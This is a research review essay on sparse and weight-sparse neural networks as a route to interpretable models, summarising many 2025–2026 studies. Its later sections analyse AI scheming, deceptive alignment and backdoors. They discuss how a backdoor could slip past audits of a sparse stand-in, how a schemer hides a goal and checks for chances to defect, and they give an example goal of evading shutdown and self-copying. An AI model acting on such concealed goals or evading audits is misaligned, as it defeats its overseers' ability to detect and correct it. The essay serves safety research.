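Neither Jin and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested whether their models are easy to read, and there is reason to doubt that they are. If half the weights are zero, a neuron with 2,048 possible inputs still has about 1,000 connections, while a neuron in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues has only a handful. Even with 90% of their weights at zero, Zhang's pruned image models needed about as many nodes per circuit as a dense model. The encouraging results for individual weights come from models in which about 98% or 99% of the weights are zero.

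The models of Cetin and colleagues are more promising. About 0.5% of their MLP neurons are active at a time, which isn't far from the 0.1% in the small story model whose neurons Korznikov and colleagues found much easier to label. But Cetin and colleagues looked only at how many neurons different words activate, which doesn't show what any particular neuron represents. They found that informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activate more neurons than fragments of web addresses do.

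Mixture-of-experts models, which save computation by using only a few experts per token, provide a more direct test. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs that use about the same computation per token. In the standard design, the model selects 38 of 768 experts, and each selected expert can add to all 768 numbers in the layer's output. In the redesigned version, each expert can write to only one of those numbers, and no other expert can write to it.

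A language model described each output number and tested the description on new text, much as in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. Here, though, a description scores higher when it fits the number it was written for better than it fits other numbers.

| Design | Total weights | Prediction error | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 104 million | 2.45 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 364 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |
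| Redesigned mixture of experts | 274 million | 2.42 | 0.523 |

The standard mixture of experts predicted text best but was the hardest to read. Running only a few experts at a time therefore isn't enough to make a layer's output readable, and where each expert can write also matters. The redesigned model was slightly better than the dense one on both measures, so making a model more readable doesn't always make it less capable. But a developer who switched from a standard mixture of experts to the redesigned model would lose a good deal of accuracy. Mankash and colleagues scored only one trained model of each design.

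*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of ordinary mixture-of-experts models. It finds that many experts have a role specific enough to describe in words, such as completing acronyms in genomics, although it doesn't claim that experts are fully monosemantic. Both findings could be right, because an expert may have a clear job even if it shares the numbers it writes to with many others.

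### A readable model at 8 to 14 times the cost

The largest of these models designed for readability limits activations instead of weights. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion weights. Before each MLP layer, the model must express its activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list.

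Storing and searching such a list at every layer is normally slow. Mack and colleagues avoid storing it by calculating each feature's pattern of plus and minus signs from the feature's number. Each sign is plus if certain binary digits of that number contain an even count of ones, and minus if the count is odd. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary, so a sign that depends on the first and last digits is plus, and a sign that depends on the first digit alone is minus. The model also searches in stages, checking a feature only if a related feature has already scored well.

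With these shortcuts, training took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long per token as for a dense model. With an ordinary list and a top-k rule, it took 3 to 16 times as long and ran out of memory in the largest case. The sparse models also needed more data. To reach the same error as a dense model, the larger one needed 20 billion tokens instead of 3 billion, and the smaller one needed 20 billion instead of 2.1 billion. Mack and colleagues put the total penalty at 8 to 14 times, or between two and three years of growth at Epoch AI's rate of 2.5-fold a year.

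This may be optimistic for a well-trained model. Three billion training tokens is very little for a dense model with 1.3 billion weights. Cetin and colleagues used 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights. Mack and colleagues' results don't show how much computing power it would take to match a dense model trained on that much text.

The improvement in readability is also mixed. The new features gave more control over the model's behaviour than sparse autoencoders added to a dense model, and switching the model's answers on three tasks took fewer changes. But they scored only 0.80 when a language model tried to describe them, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder. The attention layers are unrestricted because restricting them made the features harder to interpret. Since the weights are dense, an auditor doesn't get the short lists of connections that make weight-sparse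 circuits traceable.

### What Gao and colleagues hope to build

Gao and colleagues say their method takes so much computing power that it is unlikely ever to be used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time. They aim to build a fully interpretable model of moderate ability, perhaps at the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. If sparse training remained as inefficient at that size, such a model would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train as an equally capable dense one.

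Gao and colleagues at OpenAI hope that sparse and dense models learn similar circuits, so that a readable model could show researchers what to look for in a frontier model. They found some evidence for this, since largely the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict. But the same tokens can be hard for two models that work differently. The researchers also propose developing training methods that use less computing power and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

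## Can an existing dense model be made sparse or explained by a sparse one?

Sparse models are unlikely to catch up with the most capable dense ones, so researchers have also tried to apply sparsity to existing dense models. Some train a sparse model as a stand-in for a dense one. Others change the dense model itself, or rewrite its weights as sparser parts. There is evidence that ordinary dense models already have small circuits, which would make some of this work unnecessary.

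### Training a sparse model beside a dense one

Gao and colleagues trained four-layer weight-sparse models to imitate an existing four-layer dense model layer by layer. Before every attention layer and every MLP layer, a pair of maps called a bridge connects the two models' residual streams. The encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, using weighted sums followed by a top-k rule, and the decoder converts them back using weighted sums alone. A bridge is therefore a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's residual channels.

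The sparse model still learns to predict text, but three extra terms in its training error tie it to the dense model:

1. The first term penalises differences between the converted activations and the real ones, in both directions.
2. For the second, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge converts its activations, and the sparse model finishes the job. The penalty grows as the final predictions move away from those of the dense model alone.
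3. The third does the same in reverse, with the sparse model starting and the dense model finishing.

Two models can predict the same text while working quite differently inside. The second and third terms make such differences harder to maintain, because each model must be able to take over from the other at any layer. With eight attention and MLP layers in total, there are 256 ways to choose which model runs each layer. Ideally, Gao and colleagues would train on all of them, but they used only the mixtures that switch between models once.

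To test whether the match was useful, the researchers made a change in the sparse model and carried it over to the dense one. They first pruned the sparse model to find the circuit for a task, then picked a channel that seemed to represent something relevant. Suppose the channel is 2 for a double quotation mark and −2 for a single one, so switching from double to single changes it by −4. If the bridge connects this channel to three dense channels with weights of 0.5, −0.25 and 0.1, the matching changes in the dense model are −2, 1 and −0.4. The researchers could also apply only part of the change.

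In the first test, the prompt contained a string opened with a double quotation mark. Changing the quote-type channel steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. The second test used a different sparse model and a channel that was strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", which a new line should follow. Moving the channel towards its value for "while True" made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test. Gao and colleagues describe this as consistent with a partial edit.

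These tests show that the chosen channels correspond to something that influences the dense model's answers, but not that the dense model goes through the same steps as the sparse one. Without a sparse model, researchers can also compare a dense model's activations on two kinds of prompt to find directions that change its answers. Gao and colleagues still called their results preliminary when they presented them at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They propose using bridges only for narrow subjects because training a sparse model takes a lot of compute.

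### Closing most of the links between tokens

Making only the attention layers sparse takes much less computing power. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training two dense models, GPT-2 and the openly released OLMo-7B, so that each token takes information from very few others.

An attention head normally gives every earlier token some share of its attention, even if the share is tiny. Draye and colleagues put a gate on each link, meaning each pair of tokens in each head. The gate is either open or closed, and a closed gate sets the share to exactly zero. The chance that it is open depends on the head's score for that pair:

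chance of an open gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here is an example with three tokens. GPT-2 divides its scores by 8 before converting them to shares.

| Score | Share of attention | Chance that the gate is open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67% | 99.97% |
| 0 | 24% | 50% |
| −8 | 9% | 0.03% |

The expected number of open links is the sum of the chances, which is 1.5 here. Like the penalty of Louizos and colleagues, this sum changes smoothly, so gradient descent can reduce it. Training minimises the expected number of links while keeping the model's prediction error under a cap:

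expected links + *λ* × (error − cap)

The constant *λ* automatically falls while the error is below the cap, which lets training focus on closing links, and rises when the error exceeds the cap.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original prediction error | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Cap | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their caps. The method slightly reduces performance, although Draye and colleagues say it doesn't sacrifice any. An increase of 0.04 means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 4%. OLMo-7B largely kept its scores on standard tests.

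At this level of sparsity, most tokens take nothing from a given head. A top-k rule couldn't produce this pattern, because even top-1 keeps one link for every token in every head.

The sparse models also had smaller circuits. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of letters. Accounting for 90% of the model's preference for the right letter took 61 attention heads in the original GPT-2 but only 9 in the sparse version. Across all the tasks, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

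Training closed all but about 1 in 450 of GPT-2's links, so its circuits would have far fewer links even if the computation were no better organised. The drop in heads, though smaller, is more informative.

Sparse attention also makes it easier to trace how one part of a model influences another. When GPT-2 is given "The opposite of 'large' is", its features for "large" raise the probability of "small". Five attention heads carry 80% of this influence in the sparse model, compared with more than 40 in the original. Skipping closed links, which carry no influence, reduced the time for this kind of analysis from hours to minutes.

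However, the weights are still dense. An auditor can see that one token takes information from another, but would have to understand those weights to work out what the information is, why the gate opened, and what the MLP layers do next.

The sparse model also works differently from the original. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads for two tasks in the two versions of GPT-2, only 40–50% were the same. Individual links overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. They expected this because they wanted training to reorganise the computation. The difference doesn't matter much if a developer uses the sparse model in place of the original, but an auditor who wants to know how the original works can't simply study the sparse version.

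### Rewriting dense weights as sparse parts

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to keep the model's computation and change only how its weights are written down. They approximate a dense weight matrix *W* by multiplying two sparse ones:

*W* ≈ *AB*

This creates new units between *A* and *B*. Each unit reads a few inputs through *A* and writes to a few outputs through *B*. A unit that reads 10 inputs and writes to 10 outputs needs only 20 nonzero numbers, but it can contribute to 100 weights in the original matrix. Researchers can rank these units and switch them off, as they do with neurons.

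Yan and colleagues limit the number of nonzero entries in *A* and *B*, then choose the entries that best reproduce the matrix's outputs on a small sample of text. For one matrix in GPT-2, about 16,000 tokens were enough. According to the page for the released *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, prediction error rises by only 0.0009 at 50% sparsity and 0.008 at 75%.

At equal prediction error, the resulting circuits had fewer edges than those from a transcoder. This was also true for one matrix in the much larger Qwen3.5-27B. To check whether sparsity was responsible, Yan and colleagues split the GPT-2 matrix into dense parts that reproduced it exactly. Circuits made from these parts needed more edges, so splitting the matrix isn't enough by itself to produce smaller circuits.

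Small errors add up across a whole model. After Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, the prediction error was 3.90. Training the nonzero entries further lowered it to 3.44. They also trained a sparse model from scratch, also with 26.8 million nonzero weights, which reached 3.45 but needed 140 times as much text.

This result doesn't mean that the method can replace the sparse training of Gao and colleagues, because only about 68% of the weights in this comparison were zero, far fewer than in their sparsest models. The further training also taught the replacement to predict text, not to match the original GPT-2, so its good score isn't evidence that it computes in the same way.

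Many different pairs of sparse matrices can approximate the same dense one. The units depend on the sample of text, the starting point and the number of nonzero entries, so two auditors could get different units from the same model. Yan and colleagues therefore describe their circuits as neither unique nor complete.

The sample of text matters especially for rare behaviour. With a limited number of nonzero entries, the approximation can't be equally good for every input, so the method best fits the kinds of input in the sample. Yan and colleagues also tried a version that uses no text and only matches the weights. At 75% sparsity, it was closer to the original matrix, with a relative error of 0.366 instead of 0.415, but it predicted ordinary text less well. This version might better preserve behaviour that ordinary text never brings out, but the experiments didn't test this. Yan and colleagues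 say that neither their method nor their tests guarantee coverage of "rare, safety-relevant cases".

### Removing links that do no good

A dense model might also contain a sparse one, obscured by links that serve no purpose. Superposition creates some of these links by accident, as in the earlier example where concept A's presence lowers the reading for concept B. Researchers call such links interference weights if they are useless or harmful.

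In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for these weights in a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights. They used a transcoder to break the MLP layer into 4,096 features, then multiplied the model's matrices together to calculate all of the roughly 331 million direct links between tokens, positions, features and predictions. In one clear case of interference, the next token most strongly linked to "IN" is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this link affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

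Turner and colleagues measured each link in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much the error rises without it. A link can be strong but ineffective if other parts of the model always outweigh it, as usually happens with "utions". This makes the strength of a link an unreliable guide to its importance. They then removed the least effective links first:

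| Links kept | Approximate number | Increase in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Most links can therefore be removed, but a huge number remain. Keeping only 1% of the links, about as many as the original model has weights, badly damaged performance.

A better way of ranking links probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 links, 47.6% reduced the prediction error on average. Many of these help only slightly, and Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the links provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million links in a model with only one layer. They conclude that the model is "still dense" when described with these units. They think different units might reveal a sparser model, but they haven't found one.

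Removing links this way could also delete the evidence an auditor needs. Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness as an average over about 537 million tokens of training text. A link that matters only after a rare trigger would probably score very low and be among the first removed.

### Small circuits in an ordinary model

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption behind all these methods that dense models are too tangled to study as they are. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

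Earlier studies needed many more units, and Arora and colleagues give two reasons. First, those studies usually counted the outputs of an MLP layer instead of its neurons. Each output is a weighted sum over all the neurons, so one active neuron can affect every output. Counting neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Second, Arora and colleagues used a better method of estimating each neuron's importance. For a given prompt, it treats the nonlinear steps in the model's calculation as linear, then multiplies each neuron's activation by its estimated effect on the answer. They used these estimates only to rank the neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

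In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 of these by hand because the neurons' descriptions seemed especially meaningful. The 23 neurons formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin. Changing the activity of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. But changing the group for the concept of a state didn't alter the model's top answer.

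This is good evidence that researchers shouldn't assume they need a sparse autoencoder or another learned stand-in. Using a model's own neurons also introduces no approximation error. But the case against sparse training is weaker, because a circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. For the verb task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reproduce just over 80% of the model's preference, while the quotation circuit of Gao and colleagues has nine edges. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models are different.

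Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their main test freezes every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation, and a circuit can pass this kind of test without being faithful to the model's computation.

### Hidden behaviour can fall into the mismatch

An explanation based on a sparse stand-in is only as good as the match between the stand-in and the dense model. The post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes an attempt to replace most of the computation in Pythia-70m with features that each have few connections. Its author warns that the replacement could reproduce the original's activations by completely different means, and added a training term to discourage this. Errors also built up, even when the replacement kept all its connections, because a small mistake in one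 layer gives the next layer the wrong input.

Researchers usually judge how well a sparse stand-in matches a dense model by its average prediction error on ordinary text, which is a poor test for concealed behaviour. Suppose the dense model has a backdoor whose trigger occurs once in a million tokens. If the stand-in misses the backdoor, and its error on that one token rises by 10, the average rises by only 0.00001. Replacing a single GPT-2 matrix with sparse parts raised the average error about 90 times as much, and that counts as a very close match. If the trigger never occurs in the text, missing the backdoor doesn't affect the average. An auditor could therefore understand every connection in the stand-in without learning anything about the backdoor.

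Auditors could run the two models on the same inputs and investigate where their outputs differ. But they would still need an input that contains the trigger, and they would have to distinguish the backdoor from the harmless differences that an imperfect stand-in produces.

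## Does a limit on nonzero weights leave less room for a concealed goal?

Even a very sparse network has plenty of room for a concealed goal, so a developer who trains a sparse model from the start can't rely on lack of space to keep one out. A better argument for sparse training is that a concealed goal has to compete for weights with parts of the network that make the network more accurate.

### How much a million weights can hold

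A sparse network can store information in the values of its nonzero weights and also in their positions. If *S* of its *N* weights are nonzero, the number of ways to place them is at most about

2^(*S* × log₂(*eN*/*S*))

where *e* is about 2.718. The exponent is the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, that the positions can record. Gao and colleagues give a rougher version, in which the number of bits grows in proportion to L0 times the logarithm of *N*.

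Suppose a network has a billion weights, of which a million are nonzero. Then *eN*/*S* is about 2,718 and its base-2 logarithm is 11.4, so the positions can record 11.4 million bits. If each nonzero weight has a 16-bit value, the values add 16 million. The total is 27.4 million bits, or about 3.4 megabytes.

Describing a goal takes little capacity. For example, "Behave well until nobody can switch you off, then copy yourself to other computers and acquire as much money as possible" is about 120 characters long, or just under 1,000 bits of plain text. At 27.4 bits per nonzero weight, about 37 weights can hold 1,000 bits.

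The extra width that makes Gao and colleagues' models easier to read also increases how much they can store. With ten times as many weights in total and the same million nonzero, the position of each nonzero weight can encode another 3.3 bits.

These figures are upper bounds, because many arrangements of weights compute the same thing and training can't reach every arrangement. Reordering the 1,000 neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the layer does, and this alone accounts for about 8,500 of the bits. But even if a trained network stored only one bit per nonzero weight, 1,000 bits would need only a thousandth of its million nonzero weights.

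A more serious problem is that the number of bits in an English description of a goal isn't the number of weights a network needs to pursue it. The sentence above is short because its reader already knows what money and computers are and can work out how to get them. A network has to contain that knowledge and ability, and even simple behaviours take several connections. The circuit for closing a string has nine, so a working schemer would surely need far more than 37. But most of those connections would serve general knowledge and planning, which a capable model needs anyway, so making a model too small to plan would prevent scheming but also leave it unable to do much else.

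A limit on nonzero weights therefore still leaves room for a concealed goal. If the limit keeps such goals out at all, it does so because a weight used for a concealed goal can't be used for anything else.

### The price of a weight

The price is easiest to calculate when training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty *λ* for every nonzero weight. Take a part of the network with *k* weights that nothing else uses, and let *m* be the number of other nonzero weights. The two totals are:

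with the part: error with it + *λ*(*m* + *k*)

without the part: error without it + *λm*

The total is lower with the part if

error without it − error with it > *λk*

So a part is worth keeping if it lowers the training error by more than *λk*.

For example, suppose the penalty is one millionth per weight and a part has 200 weights of its own. To outweigh its penalty, the part has to lower the average error by more than 200 millionths. If it lowers the error by 1 on one token in 1,000, the average falls by 1,000 millionths and the part should stay. If it helps that much on only one token in 10,000, the average falls by 100 millionths and the part should go. The calculation is the same whether the part serves a hidden goal or an uncommon but legitimate skill, such as understanding a language that rarely appears in the training text.

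A part of the network that shares weights with other parts uses up less of the limit on nonzero weights. If 190 of the 200 weights also do something useful, removing the part frees only the other ten, so it has to lower the error by just 10 millionths to be kept. Gao and colleagues report that in their sparse models, especially on more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other work. They suggest that a small amount of such sharing might be fundamentally advantageous. A hidden behaviour that reused ordinary parts of the network would then be hard to eliminate by limiting nonzero weights.

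Gao and colleagues' own method fixes the number of nonzero weights instead of applying a penalty, so a model gains nothing just by using fewer. But the parts of the model compete for those weights. If the best other use of a part's 200 weights would lower the error by 150 millionths, the part is worth keeping only if it lowers the error by more than that. Carlsmith finds this competition the most compelling reason to expect training to favour algorithms that need few parameters, because the remaining parameters can be used for something else.

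If the limit allows more nonzero weights than the model can use, the model can keep a useless part without predicting any worse. Gao and colleagues' models do predict better with more nonzero weights, which suggests that a useless part would take up weights that could improve prediction. But weights compete only within their own matrix, because every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights nonzero, so a useless part may harm prediction more in one layer than in another.

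The top-k rule also removes the smallest weights, which aren't always the least useful. A useless part disappears only if its weights become smaller than the ones the rule keeps. Weight decay can cause this by shrinking every weight a little at each update. Gao and colleagues set weight decay to 0.1. With a step size of 0.01, each update would then shrink a weight by 0.1% (0.1 × 0.01), so a weight that receives no other changes would halve in about 700 updates. It would eventually fall below the cutoff and become zero.

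Dense training usually includes weight decay too, so the weights of an unused part would also shrink in a dense model. Sparse training can remove those weights completely.

### Hidden computation that is used in training

Suppose a goal has no effect on behaviour during training, like a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training text. Removing the weights that implement it leaves the training error unchanged, so any positive penalty on nonzero weights makes the total loss lower without them. Nothing in the training error would lead gradient descent to build those weights, but they could be left over from an earlier stage of training or from different data, and the penalty should then help to remove them.

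A schemer does its task well in training because it has concluded that this serves a long-term goal. If that goal disappeared and nothing replaced it, the model would have no reason to do the task well, and the training error would rise. The goal therefore lowers the training error, just as an honest model's goal does. A limit on nonzero weights would remove the schemer's goal only if the model could behave equally well with fewer nonzero weights and training reached that solution.

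Deleting a schemer's repeated check for a chance to stop cooperating may not raise the training error, even though the check's units are active. If the check always comes back negative in training, it never changes what the model does there.

| Part of the model | Active in training? | Lowers the training error? | Expected effect of a price on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour whose trigger never occurs | No | No | Removal |
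| Separate check for a chance to stop cooperating | Yes | No | Removal |
| Long-term aim that motivates good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Survival, unless training finds a cheaper replacement |
| General planning ability | Yes | Yes | Survival |

A limit on nonzero weights could remove a model's check for chances to defect, leaving a model that always cooperates even though it has the wrong aim. But this works only if the check has its own weights. A model that compares many possible actions when it plans might find a chance to defect without any weights dedicated to looking for one.

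Carlsmith describes one way a schemer might become harmless. The model might store the conclusion that it should do well in training, instead of working it out each time. Training could then fix that conclusion in place and remove the goals that led to it. A penalty on nonzero weights would encourage this, because the goals would use weights without improving training performance.

Gradient descent might not replace a concealed aim with a direct disposition to do the task well, even if that saved weights. Suppose the aim and its supporting reasoning take 100 nonzero weights, while the direct disposition takes 40. With a penalty of one millionth per weight, switching would lower the total penalty by 60 millionths. If the model builds the direct disposition first, it has 140 weights for a while, which raises the penalty without improving its predictions. If it loses the aim first, it also loses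 the good behaviour that the aim produced. Training that moves in small steps could therefore keep the concealed aim, even though it uses more weights.

Starting with a dense model makes this less of an obstacle, because the model can hold both arrangements while weights are plentiful. But as the limit tightens, the top-k rule tends to keep the arrangement with larger weights, which may not be the one that uses fewer weights.

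### Does a schemer need more weights than an honest model?

The argument for sparsity assumes that an honest model is simpler than a deceptive one. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued the opposite in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He divides a model into its knowledge of the world, its planning procedure and its goal. He assumes that training is demanding enough that any successful model must fully understand what its developers want. If so, honest and deceptive models need essentially the same knowledge and planning procedure, and differ mainly in their goals.

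The honest model has to represent the developers' goal correctly, and that goal may be complicated. The schemer's goal can be very simple, because almost any long-term goal gives the model a reason to do well in training.

An audience member objected that the schemer should be larger, because it needs its own goal as well as a model of the training process. Hubinger replied that the schemer needs more computation but not more complexity in its weights, because it can work out instructions for good behaviour from its knowledge of the world instead of storing them.

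The schemer's advantage may be tiny. Carlsmith estimates an upper limit on how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts of this complexity, each concept takes at most about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model.

A schemer has to understand honesty in order to appear honest, so it can't save parameters by leaving that concept out. The comparison therefore depends on how many parameters it takes to turn a concept the model already has into its goal. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a million billion), each with its own label. A label needs 50 bits, because 50 yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out any one concept. At one parameter per bit, an honest goal of average complexity would take at most 50 more parameters than the simplest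 possible goal, which is one part in 20 billion of the model. Carlsmith offers this as an aid to intuition and expects a proper calculation to be harder.

In a sparse model with a million nonzero weights, 50 weights would be a much larger share, one part in 20,000. Scarcity could therefore make training more sensitive to the difference, which would benefit the schemer. But such a small model would know far fewer concepts, and labels for 10,000 concepts need only 14 bits each.

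The schemer also has extra reasoning to do, and Carlsmith thinks this may need parameters of its own. The comparison is therefore:

schemer's extra weights = weights for its extra reasoning − weights saved on its goal

If the extra reasoning takes 200 weights and the simpler goal saves 50, the schemer needs 150 more weights than the honest model, so a penalty on nonzero weights favours honesty when both models have the same error. If the general planning procedure can do all the extra reasoning without additional weights, the schemer needs 50 fewer, and the penalty favours scheming. These numbers are only examples, since neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith has measured either quantity.

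The extra reasoning that scheming requires may need few additional nonzero weights in a language model. Novels, news and court reports are full of people who hide their intentions. A model that predicts such text well probably needs to represent how people deceive each other and wait for an opportunity. The weights that represent this lower the training error on ordinary text, so a schemer could reuse them instead of needing more.

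Carlsmith expects the extra running time a schemer needs for its reasoning to outweigh the parameters it saves by having a simpler goal, but a limit on nonzero weights doesn't penalize running time. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down a model's algorithm, which isn't the same as the model's number of nonzero weights.

Carlsmith also raises the possibility that an honest model, which uses all its capacity on the task, might outperform one that uses some of it on a distant aim. Similarly, a bricklayer who loves the work may develop better habits than one who does it only for the money. This advantage could matter more when nonzero weights are limited, but Carlsmith considers the argument speculative and relies little on it.

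A difference of a few dozen weights could easily be too small to affect the outcome of training. Carlsmith makes this point about ordinary models, where a choice such as when to stop training may matter more. Gao and colleagues' method can also waste that many weights on dead neurons. Many neurons in their models are dead, and thirteen with the minimum of four nonzero weights each would take up 52 weights.

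### Changing a schemer's aim without making it honest

A limit on nonzero weights might also replace one hidden goal with another. Hubinger argues that once a model is scheming, its performance in training no longer depends on its ultimate goal, because every goal that leads to scheming produces the same good behaviour. Prediction error then no longer corrects the goal, and only regularisation can still change it. A limit on nonzero weights is a form of regularisation, so it could push the model towards whichever long-term goal takes the fewest weights.

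Carlsmith suggests that if training selected strongly enough for simple goals, and the route it took to them didn't matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, only because that goal was the easiest to represent. Carlsmith doubts this would happen.

But the same pressure could weaken the motive for scheming. A model might behave well in training to protect its goal from change. If training would keep simplifying that goal however the model behaved, good behaviour wouldn't protect it, and a model that recognised this might have no reason to start scheming. The model would have to understand its own training very well, and the argument wouldn't apply if its goal were already as simple as possible.

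### The smallest circuit for a task

The theoretical case for small networks goes back to *Open question*, where Christiano raised the idea that the smallest Boolean circuit for a task would leave out an agent's reasoning about whether to cooperate. He called such an agent a daemon.

Christiano gave a second reason to expect smaller circuits to be safe. If a daemon solves the task, some part of the circuit must do the solving, so it may be possible to keep that part and discard the rest.

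Even if a smaller, safe circuit exists, it may be very hard to find. Christiano points out that a daemon's reasoning could be thoroughly tangled with the useful work and, in an extreme case, hidden by cryptography. There would then be no efficient way to turn the circuit into a smaller one that still solves the task. Gradient descent has to be reasonably efficient to be usable, so it can't be relied on to find the smaller circuit.

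A discussion under the post narrowed the claim further. The commenter Wei Dai compared the problem with human evolution. People want tasty food and friends, which helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than calculating how to spread their genes. Pursuing such goals directly takes less computing power than working out what would lead to reproduction, so the smallest circuit might well contain goals of this kind. The circuit would then keep pursuing them in new circumstances where they no longer served the original purpose.

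Christiano accepted the point and distinguished two kinds of daemon:

- An upstream daemon wants something that leads to good performance in training, as wanting food led to reproduction.
- A downstream daemon wants something else and performs well because it expects this to help it get what it wants.

Christiano said that the argument for small circuits plausibly applies only to downstream daemons, which include schemers. An upstream daemon has no separate step of deciding to cooperate that a smaller circuit could leave out.

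This limitation is less serious because an upstream daemon isn't looking for a chance to deceive anyone. Christiano thought upstream daemons were more likely but easier to deal with, since testing a wider range of situations should help reveal the problem. But an upstream daemon could become a schemer as the model grew more capable, even if its circuit was small at the beginning.

Some tasks also require a circuit to contain an agent. One commenter described a circuit that simulates any program it receives. If the program describes a person with goals, the circuit simulates that person, however small the circuit is. Christiano expected that any theorem would have to exclude such tasks. This exclusion could make a theorem harder to apply to language models, which learn from text written by people with goals.

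The analogy between logic gates and weights is also imperfect. Each gate in a Boolean circuit runs once, so more reasoning generally takes more gates, but a transformer applies the same weights to every token. If it writes out its reasoning, it can take hundreds more steps without any new weights. A limit on nonzero weights therefore restricts long chains of reasoning less than a limit on gates would.

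### Small circuits that learn

Hubinger took up Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) and argued that the smallest circuit for a task could be deceptive. The argument concerns circuits that contain a learning algorithm:

1. Some tasks come with their own training data, such as classifying an image according to a set of labelled examples. For a large enough collection of these tasks, the smallest circuit may be one that trains a new model for each task.
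2. The limit on size applies to the whole circuit. It favours a cheap way of finding models, but this won't necessarily find the smallest or safest model for each task.
3. If the search finds a deceptive model on even one task, the circuit will run that model.
4. Combining the whole collection into a single large task gives a task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

The first step depends on having many tasks. Suppose a built-in solution takes 1,000 gates per task, while a general learning algorithm takes a million gates however many tasks there are. The learning algorithm is then smaller only if there are more than 1,000 tasks.

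One commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would ever need to learn. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good solution, but the smallest circuit is by definition the best that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. If minimising size removes deception because it is unnecessary, it should also remove the search for a model and build in the result. Hubinger replied that this is implausible for very large sets of tasks, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to imagine beating something like gradient descent. The commenter still expected a combination of good built-in rules to do better than learning.

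Another commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work equally well for any other property. It also doesn't depend on the circuit performing a search. It shows that the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks can be deceptive on one of them if and only if the smallest circuit for a single task can be deceptive. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but said that the story about learning makes its assumptions plausible. The case for deceptive small circuits therefore depends more on that story than on the mathematics.

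The story is relevant to sparse models because a penalty on weights applies only to what the network stores. If a network learned from examples in its prompt, what it learned would exist in its activations, and the weights would contain only the learning procedure. Making the weights sparse would not directly limit the goals that might appear while the model was running.

A later commenter under *Open question* calls Hubinger's argument "reasonably convincing" but suggests a way round it. If penalising computation did produce safe models, and the people judging a model's answers knew this, they would trust an answer more if the model had applied the same penalty to its own internal search. Training on their judgements would then encourage the model to search safely. The commenter describes this as uncertain, and it needs evaluators who can tell how the model reached its answer.

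### Does sparse training look for small circuits?

Arguments about the smallest circuit may have little bearing on ordinary neural networks. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticise the argument that scheming is likely because so many different goals could motivate it. In the discussion that followed, Hubinger wrote that he had once thought a preference for small circuits might rule out deceptive models, but no longer did. One of the essay's authors objected to the whole approach, arguing that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed from the start, rather than comparing circuits of different sizes.

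Hubinger answered that the theory is easy to adapt to programs of a fixed size. The other side asked for an example and remained unconvinced.

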